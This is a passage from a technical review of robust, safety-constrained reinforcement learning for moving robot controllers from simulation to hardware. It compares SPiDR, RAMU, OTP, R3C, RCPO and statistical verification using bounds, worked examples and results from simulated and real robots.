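| OTP | none | normal | two small networks | average change (2%) and distance measure |
| RAMU | none | normal | none | range of change (±20%) and risk measure |
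| Action adversary | none | includes harmful actions | one full-sized policy | probability of intervention (5% or 10%) |

RAMU is the simplest to add to an existing program. It needs five critic evaluations per transition instead of one, but no additional training. OTP's networks are small, but they have to keep up with critics that change throughout training. If they lag behind, the changes they make are no longer the most harmful ones, and the cost targets are too low. The action adversary has the same weakness because it is updated only once for every ten controller updates.

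None of the three single-environment methods requires the designer to predict which limb will change, but the designer must still choose the size of the disturbance. It is hard to relate a percentage change in every coordinate to a physical difference such as a longer leg. Settings that work on one robot may also fail on another. As and colleagues found that a controller trained with RAMU's default settings succeeded in only about 12 per cent of trials on a real four-legged robot. A designer could measure the right percentage by running a standard and an altered simulator for one step from the same states and comparing the results, but these methods are meant to make the altered simulator unnecessary.

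## Penalising disagreement between simulators, and trials on real robots

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), presented by As and colleagues at NeurIPS in 2025, compares altered simulators one step at a time throughout training. It keeps domain randomization but raises the cost of any step on which the randomized simulators disagree about the next state. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators are unreliable, even if none of them predicts a violation. The researchers also tested the method on two physical robots.

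### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

Domain randomization can produce a policy that exceeds its cost budget on the real machine even when every simulator is nearly right. In an example from As and colleagues, a policy makes a single choice and then stays permanently in one of two states. The busy state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the quiet state gives neither. In simulation, action A leads to the busy state with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5, while on the real machine the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The cost budget allows a probability of at most 0.6 of entering the busy state. Training chooses action A because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation, but on the real machine it exceeds the budget. All the simulators in this example are identical, so sampling more of them or weighting them differently would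 not help.

To find out how large the excess can be, As and colleagues derived a bound. Write $p^*$ for the real dynamics and $W(p_\xi,p^*)$ for the *Wasserstein distance* between a simulator's next states and the real ones, which is the optimal transport cost when the price of each move is the distance covered. If both next states are certain, it is just the distance between them. Then

$$J_c(\pi,p^*)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_c(\pi,p_\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\xi}\big[W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big].$$

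Here *L* is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states, and $d_\xi$ is how often the policy takes each action in each state in simulator ξ, with later steps counting for less.

The proof uses episodes that start in the simulator and switch to the real machine after some number of steps. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one. The two next states are *W* apart on average, so the future cost changes by at most *L* times *W*, discounted by γ. Adding up these changes along the simulated episode gives the second term.

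With γ = 0.99, *L* = 5 and an average distance of 0.01, the second term is 4.95. A policy with a simulated cost of 8 could then have a cost as high as 12.95 on the real machine, above a budget of 10.

### The penalized cost

Because the second term is a sum over steps, training can charge each step for its own share:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L\,\max_{\xi}W(p_\xi,p^*)(s,a).$$

If the expected total of $\tilde c$ is within the budget in simulation, the real cost is too. Taking the maximum makes the penalty more cautious because it uses the simulator that is farthest from reality at that state and action.

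The published formula uses γ*L*/(1 − γ) instead of γ*L*, which makes the penalty 100 times as large when γ is 0.99. The bound already divides by 1 − γ to turn an average over steps into a discounted total, and summing the penalties over an episode repeats that conversion. The larger penalty still guarantees safety, but it rules out more policies than necessary. The extra factor doesn't affect the experiments, because the researchers set the penalty's weight by hand.

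Neither *L* nor the distance to the real dynamics can be calculated without data from the real machine. SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. It simulates the same action from the same state in *n* randomly drawn simulators, takes the variance of each coordinate of the next state, and adds the variances up:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\kappa\,v(s,a).$$

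The penalty weight κ is separate from the Lagrange multiplier. In an invented example, four simulators predict the angle and speed of one joint:

| | Joint angle | Joint speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Simulator 2 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| Simulator 3 | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| Simulator 4 | 1.12 | 2.6 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

The sum is 0.0502. With κ = 10, a step without a violation has a penalized cost of about 0.5, half that of a violation with a cost of 1.

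Almost all of this penalty comes from the joint speed, but that share depends on the units. If the angle were in degrees instead of radians, its variance would be about 3,300 times as large and would outweigh the variance of the speed. OTP and RAMU avoid this problem by measuring changes as percentages of each coordinate's movement.

Variance also grows with the square of the disagreement. If the four predictions were half as far apart, the penalty would fall to a quarter, but the penalty required by the bound would fall only by half. A weight that suits large disagreements is therefore too low for small ones. As and colleagues prove that a suitable weight makes the penalty large enough, but only under further assumptions, such as that the real dynamics are close to the simulated ones.

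### Changes to the training loop

SPiDR changes only how the program collects data:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators, as in domain randomization, and draws a further group of *n* simulators, the *ensemble*, for each one.
2. The policy acts in each simulator of the batch.
3. At every step, the program also runs the ensemble for one step from the same state with the same action, and calculates *v* from the next states.
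4. It stores the penalized cost in place of the original one, and the episode continues in the simulator where it began.
5. An ordinary constrained algorithm learns from the stored data.

R3C also runs its altered simulators for one step at a time, but it uses the results to change the Bellman targets. SPiDR keeps the usual form of the targets and trains the policy in altered simulators for whole episodes.

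### Caution without a search for the worst case

Worst-case training looks for the most harmful next state. SPiDR only measures how far apart the next states are, so the two methods can react very differently to the same step. Suppose three simulators produce next states with the following future costs, and κ is 10:

| Situation | Disagreement *v* | Future costs | Highest minus average | SPiDR's penalty |
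|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leg swings freely in the air | 0.05 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A foot lands close to an edge | 0.001 | 3, 3, 12 | 6 | 0.01 |

Worst-case training is unaffected by the disagreement about the swinging leg, which makes no difference to safety, but is strongly affected by disagreement at the edge. SPiDR does the opposite, penalizing the swinging leg more than the edge. A large *L* makes the bound cover the edge, but a weight high enough for the edge would also penalize the swinging leg. As and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may avoid high-reward states that are safe in reality, only because simulator uncertainty is high there.

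SPiDR also applies the budget to an average over simulators. With a budget of 100, if a policy has a cost of 20 on one body and 160 on another, SPiDR rejects it only if the penalties add more than 10 to the average of 90. The advantage is that training needs no opponent, no extra network and no separate budget for each body.

A more basic limitation is that the simulators can agree and all be wrong. If they are deterministic, differ only in floor friction, and all fail to model a loose joint, they make identical predictions in any state where friction has no effect. The penalty there is zero, however badly they predict the joint's movement.

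Disagreement often rises where control is difficult. On the cartpole, As and colleagues found that it grew with the size of the action. Whenever the motor was pushing, it was highest with the pole near upright, where a small difference determines which way the pole falls. In a recording of a quadruped, it rose sharply as the robot stumbled or flipped over.

### Six tasks in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks, with five training runs per method. In five of the tasks, the test changed physical parameters that domain randomization had not varied, so the designer had in effect randomized the wrong ones.

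| Task | Source of cost | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | cart position | motor gear | pole length |
| Walker, walking | joint speed | motor gear | torso length |
| Quadruped, running | joint angles | gear of some leg motors | torso density, floor friction, gear of other leg motors |
| Humanoid, walking | joint angles | gear of the hip motors | floor friction, gear of the knee motors |
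| PointGoal2 | collisions and hazard zones | motor gear | mass, damping |
| RaceCar | collisions and leaving the arena | parameters of a simple car model | tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics |

The motor gear scales the force that a motor applies. In PointGoal2, a point-shaped robot drives to a series of goals past movable vases and marked hazards.

SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, while plain constrained training and constrained domain randomization exceeded it on all of them. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the Real-World suite.

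RaceCar was the only task on which SPiDR alone stayed within the budget, and SPiDR also did much better there than RAMU overall. This is the hardest of the tests because the training simulators leave out the interaction between tyres and ground, so they could all have made the same wrong predictions. SPiDR's success suggests that the simulators disagree most when tyres matter, probably at high speed. RAMU may have failed because it only stretches or shrinks movements recorded in the simple model, which don't include the ways a sliding car moves.

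These results are weaker evidence about domain randomization in general, because the tests deliberately changed things that it had not covered. To check whether wider ranges would have helped on RaceCar, As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter in four stages, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policy exceeded the budget every time. But the mismatch was in the tyre model, so a wider throttle range would not have made the simulators model tyres any more accurately.

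They also measured how much the test cost exceeded the training cost. On every task, domain randomization underestimated the test cost by more than SPiDR did. SPiDR's total penalty was larger than the gap between simulated and test cost on all six tasks, as the theory requires, though only barely on the humanoid. This is a weak check of the variance formula, since any penalty would exceed the gap if its weight were high enough.

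The weight appears to need little tuning. On a cartpole task, the researchers tried weights from 0 to 0.95 with several ranges for the motor gear. A weight of 0.6 kept the cost within the budget for every range, but reduced the reward somewhat.

### Ensemble size and training time

More simulators in the ensemble give a steadier estimate of the disagreement. With only one simulator, the variance is always zero, so SPiDR becomes ordinary domain randomization. As and colleagues tried ensemble sizes from 1 to 128 on the walker, the quadruped and the humanoid. With eight or more simulators, the cost stayed within the budget on all three, and larger ensembles had little effect on reward.

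With up to 32 simulators, training with SPiDR took only slightly longer than with domain randomization. The ensemble multiplies the number of simulated steps, but a graphics processor can run these in parallel, and updating the neural networks takes much of the time. In a version of the cartpole task where the policy saw only small greyscale images, a million steps took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without it. The program calculated the penalty from the true state, which the policy could not see, and the cost again stayed within the budget. Extending SPiDR takes much less computation than extending R3C, because SPiDR draws combinations of parameters at random, while R3C has to simulate every listed combination at every step.

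### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

For the physical trials, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation. They tested each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

The car had to drive to a goal past three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at impact, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. Leaving the arena incurred a cost of 1 per step. A motion-capture system tracked the car.

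The Go1 had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways and turn. A step cost 1 if any joint went beyond 75 per cent of its limit in either direction. This was meant to stop the legs from hitting each other, which can happen before a joint reaches its limit and can damage the robot or make it fall. The researchers chose this cost partly because the robot measures its joint angles accurately.

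SPiDR stayed within the budget on both machines. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. The researchers saw the same outcome when they repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC, their usual algorithm.

The extra caution did little visible harm to performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

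RAMU, with its default settings, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison was uneven, because RAMU's defaults came from experiments on other simulated robots and it trained only in the nominal simulator, without any randomization. As and colleagues suggest that the lack of randomization was the main reason for the falls, and note that RAMU could be combined with domain randomization. The trials therefore show that RAMU doesn't transfer to a real quadruped without adjustment, but they provide little evidence about whether its risk-weighted costs would be safer than SPiDR's penalty if both had the same varied training.

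### Choosing the penalty weight on the robot

The researchers tuned SPiDR's penalty weight partly on the real robots. They first recorded the typical size of *v* in simulation and chose a range of weights that made the penalty about as large as the cost. On the robot, they started with the highest weight and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the budget. On the car, they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and SPiDR met the budget and performed well with 45.

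The first trial uses no real data, and As and colleagues report that it was already safe when the initial weight was high enough. The later trials use real data to recover reward. They resemble an approach by Kaushik and colleagues, cited in the paper, which trains a collection of policies in simulation and selects one through cautious tests on the real system. The final SPiDR policy therefore depends on real data as well as simulation, and its small margin applies only to the robot in its condition at the time of the trials. If a joint later wears, a policy tuned to just meet the budget may exceed it.

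Domain randomization had no such adjustment on the Go1. A natural adjustment would be to train with a stricter budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0, and the real cost fell but remained too high. At a budget of 0, the Lagrangian method failed to find a policy that met the constraint, so the result reflects the training algorithm as much as the strict budgets. A stricter budget also acts like the same penalty in every state, including those where the simulators are accurate.

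The number of trials limits what the results can show. A policy that falls in a quarter of trials still has about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten in a row. Testing several separately trained policies strengthens the evidence, and As and colleagues trained five for each weight on the Go1. The race car is harder to judge because its trials all began from roughly the same position, with the goal and obstacles fixed, so they mostly repeated one route. Its average cost could also depend on a rare fast crash that five trials might easily miss.

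The Go1 result also seems to conflict with the outdoor walks of Raibo, which stayed well within its limits after Kim and colleagues trained it with domain randomization. The training algorithm may explain the difference, since Raibo's logarithmic barrier left a wide margin even in simulation, while the Lagrangian method used on the Go1 leaves little room for simulator errors. The costs also differ, as Raibo's was a share of joint readings, while the Go1 incurred the full cost if even one joint was out of range. Neither study tested both algorithms on the same robot, so it is unclear whether a barrier would have been enough for the Go1.

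### Training a guide for a robot that keeps learning

SPiDR's policy stops learning once it leaves the simulator. But some robots have to learn their task after deployment, when exploring can violate the safety constraints. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies for this case. A *guide* first learns in simulation to move around safely, without being given a task. A *student* then learns the task in the real environment with the guide's help.

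The original method assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped this assumption and disturbed the guide's actions during training. They blended each action with random noise or with an adversary's action chosen to raise the cost. In the target environment, the student acts until a violation occurs, and the guide then takes control. The student also receives a bonus for imitating the guide, and this bonus grows while the cost is over budget.

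All the tests were in simulation. A small robot moved around obstacles in three tasks, and the researchers measured each guide's cost on 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times the normal values. For each kind of disturbance, the table shows which of six guides had the lowest worst-case cost, meaning the highest expected cost over all the combinations. It gives that cost, with the average in brackets.

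| Obstacles | Cost budget | No disturbance | Best with random noise | Best with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 (317) | 2.3 (0.2) | 38.5 (2.7) |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 (269) | 91 (21.5) | 211 (57) |
| 8 hazards, 8 vases | 25 | 537 (89) | 90 (34) | 166 (66) |

The best disturbed guides greatly reduced the worst-case cost, but only the simplest task had a guide that stayed within the budget on every combination. Random noise did better than the adversary in all three tasks, even though the adversary searches for harmful actions.

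These figures come from picking the best of six, so a designer should expect worse results. Of the 36 disturbed guides, nine had a higher worst-case cost than the undisturbed one, and more noise did not reliably reduce cost. Zubia and colleagues warn against comparing noise levels because they trained too few guides at each level to separate the effect of noise level from chance. The same doubt applies to the comparison between noise and the adversary.

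A safe guide also doesn't always make a good teacher. In the task with five hazards, the researchers tested the combination that looked hardest, a heavy robot on a slippery floor. A student with a noise-trained guide was safe almost from the start and earned more early reward than one with an ordinary guide. But in the simplest task, a guide whose own cost never exceeded 3.2 had students whose initial cost, on the worst combination, was nearly three times that of learning from scratch. Those students chose their actions at random from a learned distribution; with students that chose a single action in each state, the same guide reduced the initial cost by at least 63 per cent. A guide that is safe on its own path may still be unable to help a student that has already reached a dangerous state.

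### Training on a simplified model

Engineers sometimes leave part of the machine out of the simulator on purpose, which creates a different kind of mismatch. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, studied machines such as quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. A quadrotor's tilt affects its position, but not the other way round. They trained a policy on a model in which the aircraft instantly reaches any tilt the policy commands. In the full model, a conventional controller produces that tilt with a lag.

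Their safety requirement is stricter than a budget on average cost, because the aircraft has to stay in the safe region for the whole flight with high probability. The two are connected. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the expected total is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. For the full model they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{safe for the whole flight})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

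Here $e_0$ is the initial error in the tilt, α is the share of the error that remains after each step, β is the error added per unit of change in the command, and *D* is the limit on the expected total change in the commands over the flight. *L* now measures how strongly the tilt affects the probabilities of the aircraft's next position and velocity.

With δ = 0.025, *L* = 0.5, α = 0.8, β = 0.5, no initial error and *D* = 0.1, the guarantee is 85 per cent. If the commands change ten times as much, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. A long flight with many manoeuvres could easily involve that much change. The bound also needs some randomness in the dynamics, because without it the slightest error in tilt moves all the probability to a different next state, and no finite *L* exists.

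Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor flying to a goal on the edge of its safe region. They varied how quickly the tilt controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, with 100 starting conditions for each setting. The quadrotor left the safe region only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also tracked the commanded tilt worst.

This agrees with the direction of the theorem but doesn't test its numbers. The equations of motion in the experiment contain no random noise, so the bound doesn't strictly apply. Training also limited the average cost per step to 0.025, not the expected total over the flight. Over a 200-step episode, that limit would allow about five unsafe steps, whereas the theorem allows 0.025. Still, the result is useful for robots such as quadrotors, whose policies send targets to a low-level controller. A violation after deployment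 may come from that controller, and improving it may restore safety without changing the policy.

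## What the safety guarantees assume

Most robust methods come with theorems, and it is tempting to read these as proof that a robustly trained policy will be safe on a real machine. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set. For SPiDR, the equivalent premise is that the penalty is at least as large as the error in the simulated cost.
2. The cost critic's estimate equals the policy's true worst-case cost.
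3. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier leads training to the best policy whose worst-case cost is within the budget.

If the first two premises hold and the critic's final cost estimate is within the budget, the real robot's expected cost is also within the budget. The premise about the multiplier gives a reason to expect that training will find a policy whose estimated cost is within the budget, and that this policy will earn as much reward as the constraint allows.

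### Whether the real machine is in the set

A robust constraint covers only the dynamics in its uncertainty set, and no theorem can establish that the real system's dynamics are in that set. In the experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues, none of the 55 held-out settings was in the uncertainty set used for training. R3C's lower overshoot in those settings is therefore an experimental finding about generalization, which the robust constraint did not guarantee.

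Enlarging the set makes the premise more plausible, but it can weaken the guarantee. Ma and colleagues prove bounds on lost reward and constraint violation for their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). Both bounds shrink as training continues, but only down to a level proportional to the set's *diameter*, the largest total variation distance between any two of its dynamics at the same state and action. The first version of the paper left out the diameter term, and the authors added it after the public review discussion revealed the error.

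The term is large for simulated robots because total variation distance, like the L1 distance, is at its maximum whenever two deterministic simulators produce different next states. Choosing more similar bodies would therefore not reduce it.

A robot whose dynamics fall outside the uncertainty set may still be safe, since robots with similar bodies often behave similarly. But the safety theorem doesn't cover that robot, so the designer has to rely on tests.

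### Exact values and learned critics

The main theoretical result behind R3C is that its Bellman updates are *contractions*, meaning they bring any two sets of estimates closer together. Suppose two cost estimates, *U* and *V*, differ by at most *D* at every state, and let *TU* and *TV* be these estimates after one worst-case update. Under the dynamics that are worst for *U*, the expected next-state values of *U* and *V* differ by at most *D*, and the worst case for *V* is at least as high as its value under those dynamics. So *TU* exceeds *TV* by at most γ*D*, where γ is the discount factor, and swapping *U* and *V* gives the same bound in the other direction. If *V* is the true worst-case cost, which the update leaves unchanged, repeated updates bring *U* ever closer to it. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 falls below 1 within 230 updates.

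The proof requires a fixed policy and an exact update at every state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy changes while the critic is learning, and each update fits the critic to a small batch of stored transitions. This also changes the critic's estimates at other states, so the largest error can grow.

The data come from episodes in the nominal environment, so the critic is most likely to be wrong about postures that only altered bodies reach. Suppose the true future cost of such a posture is 20 but the critic estimates 8, and its estimates for the other next states are lower. If the step itself costs nothing and the discount factor is 0.99, the cost target is 7.92 instead of 19.8. Taking the maximum over the simulators doesn't help, because the critic has underestimated the cost in the worst one.

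An early version of the paper also states that the combined value, reward minus weighted cost, contracts in the same way. This doesn't follow when the worst cases for return and cost are chosen separately. For example, with a multiplier of 1, one pair of critics might give two next states returns of 10 and 0 and costs of 0 for both, while another pair gives returns of 20 and 0 and costs of 10 and 0. Both pairs have combined values of 10 and 0. But the lowest return minus the highest cost is 0 for the first pair and −10 for the second, so the update makes equal values differ, which a contraction can't do. The error matters little in practice, because R3C trains separate critics and each critic's update is a contraction.

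The abstract of that early version described an algorithm "with theoretical guarantees". The final abstract, from March 2021, drops those words and describes the algorithm only as mitigating misspecification. This is closer to what the theorems show, which concerns the convergence of value estimates and the direction of the multiplier update. The theorems do not bound the trained policy's constraint cost.

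### Why the multiplier can stay above zero

Mankowitz and colleagues update the Lagrange multiplier of an R3C or RC agent with the worst-case cost estimate instead of the nominal cost, so the multiplier can stay above zero even when the agent meets the cost budget in the nominal environment. For example, if the discounted budget is 10, the nominal cost is 4 and the worst-case estimate is 10, the multiplier does not change.

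A steady multiplier above zero implies that the estimated worst-case cost is close to the budget, but the estimate may be wrong because the agent never runs a whole episode in an altered body. In the example, a real walker with short thighs might have a cost of 10, which would mean that training worked as intended. The cost might also be 5 if the critic overestimates it, or 15 if the critic underestimates the cost of unfamiliar postures. The multiplier and the nominal cost could be the same in all three cases. Running the finished policy for whole episodes in the altered simulators would show which case is true.

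### When no weight leads to the best safe policy

Even with exact critics, training with a multiplier may fail to find the best safe policy. This training is meant to solve the *dual* problem, which finds the best policy for each weight on cost and then chooses the weight that gives the lowest score. The original (*primal*) problem is to find the highest reward among policies that meet the constraint, and the difference between the two answers is the *duality gap*. In ordinary constrained problems the gap is zero under mild conditions (*strong duality*), but Ma and colleagues show that it can be positive in robust ones, because the worst dynamics depend on the policy and differ between reward and constraint. A positive gap could prevent convergence or lead to a suboptimal policy, though Ma and colleagues note that multiplier methods might still converge to the best policy. The gap does not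 show that any particular trained policy is unsafe.

The example has two states, which can be pictured as a robot working or recharging. Each step of work earns a reward of 1. When the robot tries to recharge, it succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and it returns to work after one step of recharging. The constraint sets a minimum for the discounted total of recharging steps, which is a cost budget with the sign reversed. The worst success probability is 0.75 for the work reward and 0.25 for the recharging constraint.

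Ma and colleagues set the minimum at 1, which no policy can meet, since even a robot that always tries to recharge is only guaranteed 0.22. With a minimum of 0.1 and their discount factor of 0.5, the example works:

| How often the robot tries to recharge | Worst-case work | Worst-case recharging | Score at a weight of 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 42% of working steps | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
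| Always | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the constraint, but it doesn't have the highest score at any weight. The robot scores highest by never recharging when the weight is below 2.45, and by always trying to recharge when it is above 2.45. A multiplier can therefore keep rising and falling while the policy jumps between these two extremes, and training can stop while the policy is to never recharge.

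The gap here is 0.027, or 1.6 per cent of the best safe reward, but we can't tell from this example how large it would be for a walker. The gap also depends on which policies are allowed. If the robot could choose at random before each episode whether to always try to recharge or never try, and chose "always" 45 per cent of the time, it would meet the requirement on average and earn 1.755. Ma and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong duality holds for a different class of policies.

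RRPO avoids the problem because it uses no multiplier. It adapts CRPO's switching rule, records the best policy so far that met the constraint, and treats that policy's reward as an additional minimum. Its bound requires accurate worst-case estimates and a policy that visits every state often enough even under the worst dynamics. Ma and colleagues say that a method by Kitamura and colleagues can approach the exact optimum without the diameter term, but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would take 10,000 iterations with Kitamura and colleagues' method and 100 with RRPO.

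### A bound for every policy update

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* raises another objection to R3C. R3C evaluates the policy under the worst-case dynamics but improves it with a non-robust update. The worst-case dynamics can change when the policy does, so an update that improves performance under the old worst case may not improve it under the new one.

The paper's alternative, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), also works without a multiplier. Each round has three steps:

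1. The program searches for the worst dynamics for the current policy, once for reward and once for the constraint.
2. It improves the worst-case reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one.
3. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies an estimate of the worst-case constraint.

If the current policy satisfies the constraint, a theorem limits how far the next one can violate it. This limit is the error ε in finding the worst dynamics plus a term that shrinks as the policy changes less in each update. A second theorem covers updates from a policy that already violates the constraint, and its limit grows with the size of that violation. Both theorems apply to the policies during training, and R3C has no such guarantees.

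The theorems make demanding assumptions. They require the search to find dynamics within ε of the worst, and they still require the uncertainty set to contain the real machine's dynamics. The requirement on the search in effect replaces the assumption about the critic. According to the paper, a large enough neural network can meet this requirement for continuous states, but training won't necessarily find the worst dynamics even if the network can represent them.

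The theorem's constants are also large. One is the number of actions divided by (1 − γ)², which is 100,000 with ten actions and γ = 0.99. The total being bounded can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for extremely small updates. A walker has infinitely many possible actions, which makes the constant infinite. The practical version of RCPO also replaces the exact updates with approximations.

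The experiments are encouraging but small. The researchers compared RCPO with R3C and three other methods on three problems with finitely many states, using five runs each. Only RCPO satisfied the constraint on a gambling problem and a frozen-lake grid, while all the methods satisfied it on the third problem. The only test with neural networks was Point Gather, a simulated navigation task disturbed by random noise. RCPO met the constraint there and earned much more reward than three non-robust methods. The researchers did not test R3C on this task, so the results don't show whether RCPO would be safer than R3C on a robot with altered limbs.

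### Testing the finished policy

A designer can also measure how often the finished policy fails, without relying on the training theory. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, estimate this rate from independent simulated runs. Each run starts from a random state and has a random sequence of disturbances, and it counts as a failure if the policy breaks any safety limit or earns too little reward. They aimed for 99 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

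The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is ε or higher, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is at most (1 − ε)^*N*. To make this chance no larger than δ, the designer needs

$$N\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With both ε and δ at 1 per cent, *N* is 459.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure, for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
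| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

A designer who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs 662 runs for the 1 per cent target. SPiDR's policy completed ten trials on the Go1 without a fall, which gives 99 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 37 per cent.

The same approach works for a cost budget. If the average cost per step lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that after 459 episodes the true average is at most 0.071 above the measured one, with 99 per cent confidence. A walker with a measured cost of 0.02 would then be within its budget of 0.1. Running 459 episodes in each of R3C's three training simulators would take about 1.4 million simulator steps. This would compare the critic's worst-case estimate with the actual cost in each simulator, which training on nominal episodes does not do.

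Curcio and colleagues also use the test during training. When a policy fails, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set, trains further and restarts the test. Once the policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats these steps. For a cartpole, the final region was about 6 times as large as the one certified by a conventional mathematical method. For a quadrotor, it was 224 times as large.

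Repeated testing reduces the confidence. A policy with a failure rate above 1 per cent has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing any one test. If 20 of these policies are tested, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach 18 per cent. Using a smaller δ for each test would correct for this.

The verified controllers had no safety violations in simulated tests. The comparison controllers, trained with domain randomization, all failed. One that also used a Lagrange multiplier broke a limit in 2.6 per cent of cartpole scenarios and 47.6 per cent of quadrotor scenarios, even in the smaller regions. Its training goal was less strict than the test, which allows no violation at any point in a run, but the result still shows how often a controller trained this way can break a hard limit.

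### Outside the tested distribution

A statistical test needs no assumptions about critics, multipliers or duality, but its result depends on how the designer chose the scenarios. If the tests sample thigh lengths between 0.17 and 0.225, they don't show whether the policy is safe with a thigh length of 0.15, no matter how many runs they include.

Test results can provide evidence about a deployment whose scenarios overlap with those tested. If no scenario is more than five times as likely in deployment as in the test, a failure rate of at most 1 per cent in the test implies a rate of at most 5 per cent in deployment. This assumes that the simulator correctly predicts what happens in each scenario. If its contact model is wrong, the real robot may fail in a scenario that the simulated robot passed.

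A low overall failure rate, like an average cost, can hide a rare body on which the policy always fails. If the policy is unsafe for 0.5 per cent of thigh lengths and safe for the rest, 459 runs have a 10 per cent chance of missing every unsafe length.

Curcio and colleagues found that a controller can pass the test and still fail on hardware or in a more detailed simulator. They compared their final controllers with earlier ones that had passed on the first, smaller region. An early cartpole controller, trained without added noise, failed to stabilize the real machine, and neither of two early quadrotor controllers completed its course in the simulator. The final controllers did better, and the researchers take the size of the verified region as a sign of readiness for deployment.

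But the size of the region doesn't explain all the differences. Two final cartpole controllers, one trained with sensor and action noise and one without, both passed on the larger region, and simulated tests found no violations by either. With a fan blowing on the real cartpole and the cart starting 0.28 metres from its target, the noise-trained controller settled after 62 steps, while the other took all 1,000 steps of the trial.

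## Worst-case training, domain randomization and plain constrained training compared

There is no theorem for predicting how safely a neural-network controller will run on a robot with a longer torso, so the choice between training methods rests largely on experiments. In the most useful comparison, Queeney and colleagues tested plain constrained training, domain randomization, RAMU, OTP and the action adversary on the same five tasks, with the same cost budget and underlying algorithm. They did not test R3C, so OTP and the action adversary are the only worst-case methods in the comparison.

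### The shared test

The tasks, taken from the Real-World suite, were swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with the walker and the quadruped. Every method used CRPO, which switches between updates that raise reward and updates that cut cost. For each task, the researchers trained five policies per method for a million steps each, with a total cost budget of 100 per episode. They then ran each policy for ten episodes on every altered body.

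One version of domain randomization varies the same parameter as the test, over the middle half of the test range, and the other varies a different parameter.

| Robot | Changed in the test | Well-chosen randomization | Badly chosen randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | pole length, 0.75 to 1.25 | pole length, 0.875 to 1.125 | pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | torso length, 0.10 to 0.50 | torso length, 0.20 to 0.40 | floor friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
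| Quadruped | torso density, 500 to 1,500 | torso density, 750 to 1,250 | floor friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

The results below are averages over all tasks and test bodies. Reward and cost are relative to plain constrained training on the same body. The row for RAMU with plain averaging comes from the earlier paper by Queeney and Benosman, which used the same set-up.

| Training | Safe rate | Relative reward | Relative cost |
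|---|---|---|---|
| Plain constrained | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with plain averaging | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Action adversary, 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Action adversary, 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

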